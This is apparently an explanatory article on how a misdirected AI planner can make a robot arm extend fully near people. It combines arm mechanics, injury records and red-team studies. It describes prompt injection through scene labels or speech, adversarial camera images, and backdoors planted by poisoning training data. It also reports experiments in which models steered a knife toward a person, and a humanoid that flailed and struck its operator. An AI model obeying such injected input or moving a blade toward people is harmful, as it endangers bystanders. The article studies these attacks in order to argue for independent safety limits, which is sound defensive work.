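# When a misdirected planner fully extends a robot arm near people: the hazards and the limits that reduce them

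## How a wrong plan makes a robot arm extend fully

A robot arm is a chain of stiff links connected by motor-driven joints, with one end fixed to a floor, table or cart and a tool at the other. Factories have used such arms for decades, mostly behind fences and mostly to repeat motions that an engineer had programmed. Manufacturers now also sell arms for work beside people without a fence. Researchers have begun to let AI models choose the arm's movements. Such a model, called the planner, takes in a camera picture and a sentence such as "bring me the bottle" and works out what the arm should do next. If the planner goes wrong, the arm can stretch to its full length through a spot where someone is standing. How badly that hurts the person depends as much on the arm's mechanics as on the AI.

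### The arm

The *Preface* to Universal Robots' manual for its small UR3e arm describes the usual layout, which imitates a human arm. The base fixes the arm in place. The shoulder and elbow make the large movements, and the wrist joints make the fine ones. The last wrist joint carries the tool flange, a plate to which the user bolts a gripper, a screwdriver or a welding torch. A controller in a separate box coordinates the joints.

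A robot arm is fully extended when its elbow is straight and its hand is as far from the base as it can go. That distance is the arm's reach.

All the arithmetic uses one example arm, the LWR III, which has a reach of 1.1 m, weighs 14 kg and has joints that turn at up to 120 degrees a second. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built this seven-jointed lightweight arm for physical contact with people, and I chose it because DLR also ran it into crash-test dummies. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes those tests and gives the reach and weight. The joint speed comes from DLR's *LWR III* data sheet, which lists a maximum reach of only 936 mm, perhaps because DLR measured to a different point on the arm. DLR's *Mechatronic design of the LWR III* gives a slightly lower joint speed of 1.9 radians (109 degrees) a second. The example is not extreme.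 Universal Robots' *UR10e Specification* lists a reach of 1.3 m for a commercial arm, and the same 120 degrees a second at the base and shoulder.

### From an instruction to a moving joint

Suppose someone at a workbench asks the example arm for a screwdriver that lies 40 cm from its base. The planner has to turn the request into actions, each of which is one command to the arm. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an older arrangement in which a language model picks from a library of ready-made skills ("move to this location", "grab this object") and ordinary robot code performs each one. A vision-language-action model replaces the library with a single neural network that takes in the images and the instruction and outputs the movement directly. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin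 and colleagues, 2026) lists hand velocities, joint torques and small changes of pose (position plus orientation) among the outputs in use.

A single wrong choice of named skill or target pose is enough to extend the arm fully. Small displacements can add up to the same extension without any one of them looking alarming. For example, 35 steps of 2 cm increase the hand's reach from 40 cm to 1.1 m, and each step passes a rule that forbids steps longer than 5 cm. Some models also issue actions in chunks, which are sequences of future movements computed from one observation of the scene. If a person walks in after that observation, the rest of the chunk doesn't change unless something outside the model interrupts it.

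To stop the extension this early, Kim and colleagues propose a "decision gate" that screens each plan before any of it runs and sends a bad one back for replanning. Such a gate could catch a plan to fetch the screwdriver from where a colleague is standing. They would not rely on it alone, since many plan-checkers are also language models, open to the same hallucinations and manipulation as the planner. They also would not rely on training the planner to behave well, which they argue improves its typical behaviour but provides no safeguard when the planner fails.

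A second check can sit between the planner and the arm and examine only the action. The simplest version is an action limit, which bounds what one command may specify or the positions that commands may reach. If the limit rejects every hand position more than 80 cm from the base, the planner cannot make the example arm straighten fully, but the arm also cannot reach the far end of the bench. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which wraps an unmodified vision-language-action model, forecasts the probability of a hazard, and can return the arm to an earlier safe position. Checks on actions also miss dangers that depend on what an action means. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing over a knife, where a filter that tests for collisions cannot infer that the handover is dangerous.

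Next the controller converts the requested hand position into joint angles, a calculation that engineers call inverse kinematics. A point 40 cm away has several solutions, some with the elbow up and some with it down. A point 2 m away has none. Some controllers then stop with an error, while others may drive the arm to the nearest posture they can compute, which is full extension. If the action is a velocity, the controller has to solve

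$$\dot{q} = J^{-1} v$$

where $v$ is the wanted velocity of the hand, $\dot{q}$ is the list of joint speeds that would produce it, and $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix that links the two in the arm's present posture. Mecademic's *Robot singularities* uses this equation to explain why certain postures cause trouble: there $J$ has no inverse, and close by the joint speeds become enormous. In the past, according to Robohub's *3 types of robot singularities and how to avoid them*, a robot simply stopped with an error message when the calculation asked too much of one joint.

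That error will stop some unwanted extensions, but largely by luck, because its purpose is to protect the robot. A target at 1.08 m, which leaves the elbow somewhat bent, can go through without triggering it, and a planner that outputs joint torques bypasses inverse kinematics altogether.

Motor control comes after that. Each joint of the LWR III has position sensors, a torque sensor and a controller that recalculates about 3,000 times a second. Even at top speed, the hand moves less than a millimetre between calculations. This precision doesn't protect against a wrong plan, because the motors carry out a bad target as exactly as a good one. The torque sensors can help in a collision, but only once the arm has touched someone. According to DLR, software can compare their readings with a model of the arm, detect a collision anywhere along the structure and switch the joints to a soft, yielding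 mode.

The last barrier is the robot's safety-rated functions, which are limits and stops that hardware and software enforce separately from the task program, with a reliability that the maker has to state and verify. The UR10e has 17 of them, all configurable, so somebody has to choose the values. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for roughly this type of protection, "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that an arm cannot enter.

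### Where a misdirected plan comes from

A misdirected plan departs from what the operator intended, and it can arise without an attack on the robot. Kim and colleagues note that current models hallucinate, locate objects inaccurately and estimate their own uncertainty poorly when conditions differ from the training data. For example, a model might mistake a screwdriver's reflection in a window for the screwdriver itself and place the target behind the glass.

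More ordinary mistakes happen when one piece of software passes data to another. Suppose the screwdriver is 40 cm from the robot's base and 1 m from a camera on the far side of the bench. If the planner treats the camera's measurement as the distance from the base, the hand goes out to 1 m instead of 40 cm. Mismatched units can cause a similar error. If the planner sends "40", meaning centimetres, to a controller that expects metres, it requests a point 40 m away. Whether the arm then freezes or stretches out as far as it can depends on the inverse kinematics.

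An attacker can manipulate a robot through anything it sees or hears. Li and colleagues point out that vision-language-action models inherit the weaknesses of the language models they contain, including prompt injection, in which an outsider's text works as if it were an instruction. On a robot, that text could be a label in the camera's view or a sentence spoken within range of the microphone. An attacker can also alter the camera image or place a printed pattern in the scene so that the network computes a different movement, although a person would notice nothing important.

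Tampering can start even earlier, in the training data. Developers train these models on recorded demonstrations of robots at work, often from many contributors. Open X-Embodiment, one of the main collections, holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, probably too many for anyone to review by eye. A few poisoned recordings can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular object or situation appears.

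Whether a wrong plan comes from a unit error or an attack makes little difference to the person beside the arm. From inverse kinematics onward, the robot processes the same sort of numbers in either case. An 80 cm action limit restricts both, unless an attacker can change the limit as well as the plan.

### Why full extension matters

The most obvious danger of full extension is that the arm can reach more of the floor. An arm that works within half a metre of its base covers a circle of about 0.8 square metres, while one that reaches 1.1 m covers 3.8 square metres, nearly five times as much. The first joint of the LWR III turns 170 degrees either way, so almost the whole circle is within range. People judge where it is safe to stand from where the arm usually goes, so someone 90 cm from a robot that has stayed within half a metre all morning has no visible reason to step back.

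Then there is speed. A hand on a turning arm moves at the joint's speed in radians multiplied by its distance from the axis. For the example arm, 120 degrees a second is 2.09 radians a second, and

$$2.09 \times 1.1 \approx 2.3 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 8 km/h, a jogging pace. With the hand drawn in to 40 cm, the same joint at the same speed moves it at only 0.84 m/s. So a cap on joint speed alone permits very different hand speeds, and to keep the hand at 0.25 m/s in full extension the joint may turn at no more than 13 degrees a second.

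The 2.3 m/s figure is approximate. DLR's smaller values for reach and joint speed give 1.8 m/s. Adding a 15 cm tool raises the estimate from 2.3 to 2.6 m/s, and the arm can briefly exceed that if the shoulder and elbow swing in the same direction together. But the arm needs time and room to accelerate, so it may not reach these speeds in a short movement. Haddadin and colleagues ran their crash tests at up to 2.0 m/s and described this as almost the arm's full speed, which is consistent with the estimate.

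The third reason is that full extension is a singularity, a posture in which the hand cannot move in some direction however the joints turn. For example, a person holding an arm straight can still swing the hand up, down and sideways, but cannot move it any further out. Bonev's *Singularities in six-axis vertically-articulated industrial robots* describes how, near a singularity, some joints suddenly turn very fast while the hand slows down.

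A simplified arm shows how quickly this sets in. Take two links of 0.55 m each, ignore the wrist, and let θ be the angle by which the elbow falls short of straight. The hand is then 1.1 cos(θ/2) metres from the shoulder, and to push it straight outward at speed $v$ the elbow has to turn at $v / (0.55 \sin(θ/2))$. For a gentle 0.25 m/s:

| Elbow bend θ | Distance of hand from shoulder | Elbow speed needed |
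|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.78 m | 37°/s |
| 60° | 0.95 m | 52°/s |
| 20° | 1.08 m | 150°/s |
| 10° | 1.10 m | 299°/s |

At some bend between 60 and 20 degrees, the required elbow speed exceeds the joint's maximum of 120 degrees a second. If the elbow runs at that maximum, then at a bend of 10 degrees the hand moves outward at only 0.10 m/s while the elbow moves sideways at nearly 0.6 m/s. A person level with the elbow may therefore be hit harder than one in front of the hand. Universal Robots' manual page *Singularity* tells users to expect sudden fast movements as the arm approaches or leaves such a posture, and to set safety limits on the elbow's speed and acceleration. The same geometry lets a nearly straight arm press outward far harder than a bent one.

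### Free impact, clamping and sharp tools

The arm's effect on a person depends heavily on whether the struck body part can move away after the blow. In a free impact it can, while in clamping a fixed object, such as a wall or a table, holds it against the robot. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, divide a collision into a brief impact and a longer contact after it. The longer contact pushes a person who can recoil but crushes someone with a wall behind them. Haddadin and colleagues add other cases, including a body part caught between the robot's links and secondary impacts, such as a fall after the first blow.

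The model that Zanella and colleagues work through gives a feel for the gap. The energy that goes into squeezing the tissue is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}\, v^2$$

where $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part and $m_R$ is the arm's reflected mass, meaning the mass it appears to have at the point and in the direction of contact. In the crash-test posture the LWR III had a reflected mass of about 4 kg. A forearm counts as 2 kg. At 2.3 m/s a free forearm therefore takes about 3.5 joules. Clamping makes $m_H$ effectively infinite, and the figure rises to 10.6 joules, three times as much. That covers only the first impact, and against a clamped forearm the motors can go on pushing. (The 4 kg changes with posture and direction, so these numbers illustrate the ratio and do not predict an injury.)

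An extending arm can cause both free impact and clamping. A straight arm moves fast when it sweeps sideways, and in open space it hits a person without trapping them. Over the last few centimetres of straightening, the hand moves slowly outward and clamps anyone standing between it and a wall.

Everything so far assumes blunt contact. A sharp tool concentrates the force, and the same force on a square millimetre instead of a square centimetre produces a hundred times the pressure. The usual crash-test measurements of head acceleration, neck force and chest deflection don't predict cuts and stabs well. For soft-tissue injury, *Safety analysis for a human friendly manipulator* drew on experiments on swine with the same DLR arm. Zanella and colleagues find that, for a given limit on pressure, the permissible speed falls in proportion to the contact area, so a speed that is acceptable with a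 rounded gripper can be far too high once the arm has picked up the screwdriver.

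## Injuries on record from unexpected robot motion

Nearly all the evidence on how robots injure people comes from factories with conventionally programmed arms. These arms pose the same mechanical hazard to a person in their way as a misdirected arm does.

### Deaths and injuries in official statistics

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. The study, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), used a national census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories. The census has no code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", read every match, and kept only the deaths that involved a robot.

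The rows below overlap, since one death can fit several of them.

| Feature of the death | Deaths (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 | 83% |
| Robot touched the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Event coded as "caught in or compressed by" equipment | 25 | 61% |
| Event coded as "struck by" equipment | 5 | 12% |
| Maintenance under way | 24 | 59% |
| Description mentions a robotic arm | 19 | 46% |

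Under this coding, five times as many people died from being trapped as from being struck, which fits the mechanics of clamping. But each death gets only one event code, so a death that involved both a blow and trapping is counted under just one of them. Layne describes 32 of the robots as striking people, yet only five deaths carry the "struck by" code, so in many cases the robot probably hit the person first and then trapped them.

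Of the 17 cases in which the description gives the type of maintenance, 12 involved small jobs (clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting). During production a fence keeps everyone out, so the maintenance worker is often the only person the robot could hit. This pattern therefore doesn't show that people are safe around robots the rest of the time. If the example arm works at an open bench, somebody is within its reach all day. For traditional robots, Layne recommends guarding the cell, then shutting off and locking the power before anyone does non-routine work on the machine, but that doesn't help someone whose job is to stand next to a moving arm.

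Most of these deaths appear to involve traditional industrial robots, which can weigh more than an adult. The count is therefore weak evidence about whether a 14 kg arm could kill someone.

The death count is also probably too low. Layne suspects that the search missed some cases, partly because it left out words such as "manipulator". Safety+Health's *NIOSH center to focus on safe integration of robots in the workplace* gives a higher, earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, a shorter period. Different criteria may explain the gap, since a plain search for "robot" also returns people who worked with robots but died of something else.

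The accident database of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace rules, has the same problem. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 events from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them marked fatal. One of the nine is a death from natural causes, and one of the injuries is a burn from a wrench that touched a live electrical part. The list also omits an injury record from 5 February 2019 whose title contains "Robotic Arm".

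Figures on nonfatal injuries are less complete. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* covers 77 accidents that employers reported to OSHA as severe between 2015 and 2022. It attributes 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, to the 54 accidents with stationary robots. It recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

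*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers a larger sample from South Korea, counting 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Robots trapped the worker in over half of the accidents and hit the worker in about a third, according to *Robots make workplaces safer but bring risks*, a summary of the study by the supplier MSC Direct. Trapping was still more common than blows, but by a much smaller margin than among the deaths Layne studied. This difference would be expected if trapping is more likely to kill, though the two countries may classify accidents differently.

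*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* comes closest to providing data on arms without fences. It attributes 57.9% of claims to contact with objects and equipment and another 20.6% to overexertion and similar strains, which have little to do with being hit by a robot. It also classes 75.7% of claims as work with robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. That share looks too high for a period that began years before collaborative arms were common. The category may include any arm that someone worked close to, so it would be risky to apply the figure to modern collaborative arms.

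### Two accidents in the OSHA records

OSHA's short accident abstracts describe individual cases, and a public register of robot incidents, The Machine Record, reproduces them.

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a robotic cell, the enclosed area where robots work, to adjust a sensor. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the employee then told the operator to restart the equipment to check the adjustment. Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's pod, presumably its section of the cell. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds a part in place. A probe on the jig pierced the skull, and the employee died.

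Nothing in this account suggests that the robot malfunctioned. It was probably making the same downward movement as in the previous two cycles, but this time someone was underneath. OSHA mentions no gate, light curtain or other device that would have stopped the robot when the employee stepped into the pod. Locking off the power would have saved the employee's life, but it would also have prevented the test, because the employee wanted to see the robots move. The cell needed a safeguard that works while the robot is running. A slow test speed might have given the employee time to step back, but a slow robot can still press a person's head onto a probe.

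At 9:15 a.m. on 5 February 2019, a robotic arm ruptured an employee's intestines. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, the employee was troubleshooting a laser and had gone inside the machine and closed its interlocked door before the arm struck. The employee went to hospital. The injury is missing from OSHA's keyword list.

A door interlock stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, while the door is open. It protects people only if the machine is empty whenever the door is closed. Here the employee had closed the door from the inside, so the interlock may have worked correctly without protecting them. A padlock on the power supply, with the key in the employee's pocket, would have protected them even with the door closed, as would a sensor that detects a person inside. OSHA mentions neither, and it doesn't explain what started the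 arm or whether the arm pinned the employee against something.

SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a robot killed an 18-year-old on 2 December 2024 after he entered its cage to clean a sensor. Sensors at the entrance had stopped the robot when he went in, but a coworker at the control panel, who didn't know he was still inside, restarted it by resetting the machine.

In other cases, the arm moved when no one intended it to. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which rules on disputes over OSHA's citations, decided a case about a June 2016 incident at an Alabama car-parts plant. According to OSHRC's *Decision and Order*, several employees, including two supervisors, entered a gated cell because a sensor fault had stopped the equipment. An arm then activated unexpectedly and struck a 20-year-old machine operator who had worked there for about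 three months. She died the next day. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) describes her injuries as "crushing" and puts the company's penalties at $1.3 million.

The accident most like an unwanted extension happened in the weld department of a Michigan plant. According to Michigan State University, a robot carried a part out of its own cell into the neighbouring one, where a woman was working. The robot struck her head and crushed it between the part and the metal fixture it was loading. Nobody had locked off the power. Checking only her own cell would not have covered the robot next door.

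A physical stop that limits a robot arm's movement can also give the robot something to crush a person against. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes the death of a 34-year-old man who operated a die-casting system in Michigan. The plant had installed a steel pole, four inches thick, to restrict unwanted movement of the arm. In July 1984 someone found him pinned between the pole and the back end of the robot, which had stalled but was still pressing on him. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, adds that he had crossed the safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, bypassing its interlocked entrance, and apparently thought the robot's back end was safe.

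### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have limbs similar to industrial robot arms, but they operate in shows, offices and laboratories rather than in enclosed cells. Trained neural networks often generate their movements. The evidence on injuries from these robots so far consists mainly of videos and one lawsuit.

Futurism describes footage of a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot flailed on the ground and hit him in the nose, and the video later shows him with a nosebleed.

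The circulating explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for Booster Robotics. Chen wrote on X that Unitree trains the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that the blow possibly broke the man's nose. Futurism reports no investigation or statement from Unitree that supports this, and Chen's apparent employer competes with Unitree. The explanation is still plausible, and Futurism observes that G1s in other videos often, though not always, thrash after falling.

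If Chen is right, the robot was pursuing the goal its developers had trained into it and had not been hijacked. Training that rewards getting up but doesn't penalize hitting people nearby can produce this behaviour even when the software has no faults. The accident would then be similar to a misdirected plan, although the thrashing came from the robot's balance control rather than from a planner that misinterpreted an instruction.

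A second video shows a G1 kicking a man in the groin while imitating his martial-arts moves. The robot seems to have copied the man's own kick while standing too close to him.

The claims about the American company Figure AI are more serious and less certain. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he accuses Figure of dismissing several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Gruendel's lawyer says Figure fired him in September, days after he warned its chief executive and chief engineer about the harm its robots could do (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

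Gruendel alleges that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), the complaint bases this on internal impact tests in which the F.02 model allegedly produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a stainless-steel refrigerator door and, in Futurism's account, narrowly missed an employee. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, Notebookcheck reports.

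Even if every allegation is true, this is a near miss and a set of test results, and no one was injured. Whether a peak force causes a fracture also depends on contact area and clamping. "Malfunction" could mean anything from a faulty motor to a bad command from the planner.

### Whether a misdirected planner has injured anyone

None of these studies, accident records or news reports traces an injury to an AI planner that an attacker had hijacked or that chose the wrong movement on its own.

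These records are weak evidence of safety, mainly because they end too early. Layne's data on deaths end in 2017, the Korean accident data in 2019, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022. In those years, hardly any factories used a language model or a vision-language-action model to choose an arm's movements.

Few people work within reach of such arms even now, and a short record without injuries leaves room for a considerable risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 AI-planned arms each spent 1,000 hours near people and hurt nobody. For zero events in $N$ hours, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/N$, or

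$$\frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 3 \text{ injuries per million hours.}$$

Someone who spent 2,000 hours a year beside one of these arms could still face a yearly injury risk of about 0.6%, or one injury for about every 170 workers. The calculation also assumes that every injury would be reported and that nobody was trying to cause one. Attacks don't happen at a steady rate that could be estimated from past operating hours. A robot might run for years without trouble until someone has a reason to attack it, and researchers have already induced models to order dangerous movements in experiments.

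A hijacked robot that badly hurt a bystander in public would probably make the news, since a nosebleed did. The absence of such reports therefore suggests that these injuries are not yet common, at least where people have phones and no employer controls the footage.

A planner's error in a workplace could easily be mistaken for an ordinary accident. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that robot injuries have no standard classification codes and that injury databases lack detail on how each accident happened. An investigator would need to know what visual and audio input the planner had received and which actions it had issued to recognise a misdirected plan. OSHA's four-sentence abstract of the 2019 injury doesn't identify what started the arm, so it could also describe an injury caused by a planner sending the arm to the wrong place.

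## Experiments in which misdirected models moved an arm dangerously

Researchers have deliberately misdirected robot arms, mostly in simulation and sometimes on real hardware. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect, but that effect isn't always dangerous. In *AttackVLA* (2025), three attacks on a real seven-jointed arm succeeded in 20% to 50% of trials, assuming an attacker who could alter the model's camera images or its training data. The attack with the 50% rate made the arm carry out a task the attacker chose, such as dropping fried chicken into a rubbish can, which would not endanger a bystander.

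To judge the danger, a reader would want to know what the arm did, how close it came to a person, how fast it was moving and what protection was on.

### A knife that moved towards a person

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the objection that an attack which only makes a robot stall or fail at its task may not be a safety problem at all. Huang and colleagues therefore took their definition of danger from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. It describes four ways to share a space with a robot:

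- the robot stops when someone enters (a safety-rated monitored stop);
- the person guides the robot by hand;
- the robot adjusts its speed to the person's distance (speed and separation monitoring);
- the robot may touch people, but only with limited force (power and force limiting).

The experiments used three classes of violation. A *critical* violation, based on the monitored stop, means that an arm with a hazardous tool comes closer to a person than a set distance. A *dangerous* violation, based on speed and separation monitoring, means that the hand or the object it carries moves too fast, or that the gripper lets go at the wrong moment. A *risky* violation means that, with nobody nearby, the arm hits an object it should have avoided.

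None of ANNIE's classes draws on power and force limiting, so the scores don't measure how hard the arm would hit or press. ANNIE also borrows the monitored stop, which in the specification halts the robot when a person walks in, but uses it only to score the outcome. Because nothing halts the arm, the simulated results describe a robot whose separate safety functions are missing or switched off.

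The simulation used a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed research arm, in nine tabletop tasks with 20 test sequences each. Two fairly small models, Baku and ACT, controlled the arm. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model's internal workings and can change the camera images before they reach it.

| Class | Example task | Baku: average of three tasks (range) | ACT: average of three tasks (range) |
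|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut an apple with a knife | 83% (70–100%) | 60% (30–100%) |
| Dangerous | Place a cup on a plate | 60% (10–100%) | 43% (20–60%) |
| Risky | Pour wine into a cup | 53% (30–80%) | 47% (10–100%) |

I calculated these averages from the task-by-task results, and two of them differ from the figures in the paper's introduction. Averaged over both models, I get 72% for critical violations and 52% for dangerous ones, whereas the introduction gives 52% and 67%. The figure for risky violations is 50% in both. Each class has three tasks and the results range widely, so none of the averages deserves much weight.

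Under attack, Baku strayed much further from its normal path than ACT did. ACT's path almost overlapped its normal one, yet the knife came too close to the person in half of the apple-cutting runs. Even a small deviation can be dangerous when the tool is sharp and the person is already near it. An action limit that rejects only long steps or distant targets would probably let most of ACT's movements through.

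The attack's success rate on one task fell from 50% to 10% when the attacker had no access to ACT's internals. Huang and colleagues had to prepare the attack separately for each task, and they say it works poorly on other tasks.

A later hardware experiment used a UR3, a small Universal Robots arm, with a knife in its gripper and ACT trained to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and approached them. With only ten trials, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

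However, Huang and colleagues applied the attack to recorded sequences of images and movements, then replayed the resulting movements on the robot, so the model wasn't controlling the arm live. The test shows that a real arm will carry out the movements, but not that an attacker could produce them in real time over a network. It also doesn't show whether the model, given fresh images, would have corrected its mistake or drifted further off. If the person had stepped aside, a replayed movement would have continued towards the empty spot, while a live attack might have followed them.

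The account of the test doesn't give the knife's speed, how far from the person it stopped, or the safety settings on the UR3. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) credits ANNIE with bridging the gap between attacks on models and real-world safety assessment, but that seems too generous. ANNIE defines danger in terms of people and distances, which few attack studies do, but "approached a nearby human" could describe a blade 50 cm away or one touching a sleeve.

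### One object in the wrong place

A robot can also do harm when its instruction is harmless and its camera works properly. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six vision-language-action models in simulated kitchens and living spaces. Zhang and colleagues left the instruction unchanged and added or moved a single object, such as a knife lying on the bowl the robot had to pick up. Their method requires no access to the model's internals, only the ability to arrange the scene and watch how the robot moves.

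The models committed the intended violation in 64.9% (OpenVLA) to 95.5% (π0.5) of trials. For example, a robot told to put a bowl on the stove picked up the knife from the bowl's rim and carried it around for the rest of the task. In other runs it knocked over wine bottles or put a book on a lit burner.

These rates come from scenes that Zhang and colleagues had tuned against each model, so they don't estimate how often a robot would go wrong in an ordinary kitchen. Before the tuning, the rates were between 39% and 57%. In unaltered scenes, π0 committed violations in 0.5% of trials, partly because those scenes had no knife for the robot to pick up. Garbled instructions or blurred images raised that rate to 5.2% at most.

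The better models had more accidents. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks against OpenVLA's 76.5%, but had a violation rate of 90.5% against 64.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions well is more likely to trigger the hazard. That seems right to me, because a clumsy robot often fails before it reaches the knife. If so, progress in robot models won't by itself reduce this type of accident.

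Two simulated runs resemble clamping. In one, the robot tried to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the bottom drawer, already open, blocked its way. It stayed almost still and kept pushing with more than 100 N, about the weight of 10 kg. In the other, it failed to push a plate across the table and pressed against the tabletop instead, again exceeding 100 N over repeated attempts. Neither run involved a hand, but if one had been in the way, the model might have pushed just as persistently. The peak forces could have been well above 100 N, which is only the default threshold of the software's force check.

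RedVLA's four hazard categories are damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings, such as fire. None covers injury to a person, and neither do the hardware tests, in which π0 and π0.5 controlled real Franka arms. The arms completed over 90% of their pick-and-place tasks when no objects were added to the scene. With a knife on the target object and cups along the path, they grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. The models ran live, unlike ANNIE's replayed sequences, so these tests are stronger evidence that a real arm will pick up a blade without being asked to. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a person within reach or any measured force.

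### Targets beyond the arm's reach

RedVLA's hazards include target objects that move progressively out of the robot's reach, an obvious way to make an arm stretch. Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate rate for those scenes or describe the arm's posture in them.

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) gives more detail on unreachable targets. Joy had a language model (Llama-3) and an ordinary scripted planner each control the same simulated arm for 75 episodes under identical conditions, with the task of moving a block across a table. Joy then introduced faults: out-of-date position data, a slipping grip, corrupted text from the planner, and targets shifted beyond the arm's reach. There was no attacker, and the shifted targets represent errors such as a badly calibrated camera.

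Overall, the scripted planner succeeded in 64% of episodes and the language model in 44%. The whole difference came from the corrupted text. A checking step rejected the damaged plans and the arm didn't move, so this fault lowered the language model's score without creating any danger. The fault couldn't affect the scripted planner, which doesn't pass its plans on as text. In the other 60 pairs of episodes, the two planners had matching results.

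Only the unreachable targets set off the safety monitor:

| Outward shift of the target | Scripted planner: incidents | Scripted planner: final error | Language model: incidents | Language model: final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 0 | 18 cm | 1 | 18 cm |
| 14 cm | 0 | 22 cm | 1 | 32 cm |
| 26 cm | 2 | 28 cm | 2 | 27 cm |

(The final error is the distance between the block and its destination. The shifts are the ones Joy lists, although the accompanying formula gives 12 to 30 cm.)

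Both planners always failed when the target was unreachable, which fits Joy's conclusion that physical faults affect them equally. But safety incidents began at a smaller shift with the language model than with the scripted planner. This is weak evidence that language models are more dangerous, because the five episodes in each condition gave identical results and so amount to one observation. The results do support the more modest claim that a scripted planner with a bad target can also cause an incident, so replacing the language model with a script wouldn't remove the hazard.

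The monitor recorded an "incident" when a block left a set region around the table or when the arm hit an object with more than 3,000 N. That force is roughly the weight of 300 kg and thirty times RedVLA's threshold. An impact of 2,900 N would not have counted as a collision. Joy chose the threshold because the simulation produced 2,000 to 2,600 N when the gripper held a block. A real gripper of this size squeezes with about 100 N, so the simulated forces are probably unrealistic. The lack of recorded collisions in Alpha is therefore very weak evidence that a person standing nearby would be safe.

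Alpha came closest of these experiments to an unwanted full extension. Its controller doesn't stop with an error when a target is out of reach, so the arm probably ended up almost straight. Joy doesn't report the elbow angle, the hand's distance from the base or the hand's speed, so this is a guess.

### Newer models and people nearby

ACT, OpenVLA and Llama-3 are old or small by the standards of late 2026. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers six current general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical arm. In some tasks an outsider plants instructions, and in others the user asks for something unsafe or a hazard appears partway through. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The lowest and highest rates may not be comparable, because 76.92% is 10 out of 13 and so probably comes from the physical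 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues count potential harm as harm. Carrying a knife over someone's hand counts even if the knife never touches it, and so does carrying a cup of milk over a power strip, as GPT-6 Astra did. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it makes the figure an even less direct measure of injuries.

With a real person in view, some models became so cautious that they struggled to do the task, although they had proceeded smoothly in similar simulated scenes. Simulated tests may therefore overstate how readily a model moves an arm towards someone. Relying on this caution would be unwise, because a model that has misread the scene may not detect the person.

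*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts simulated human hands in the robot's path. The hands hold various objects and may be still or moving. Cui and colleagues check only whether the arm keeps a set clearance, so a light brush against a knuckle and a full-speed blow would each count as one violation.

### Does chatbot alignment carry over to robots?

Much of the work on making language models safe trains them to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in April, argues that this approach doesn't carry over to robots. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful no matter who sends it, but the danger of a robot's action often depends on what else is in the room. George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand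 (Penn Engineering, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, 2026).

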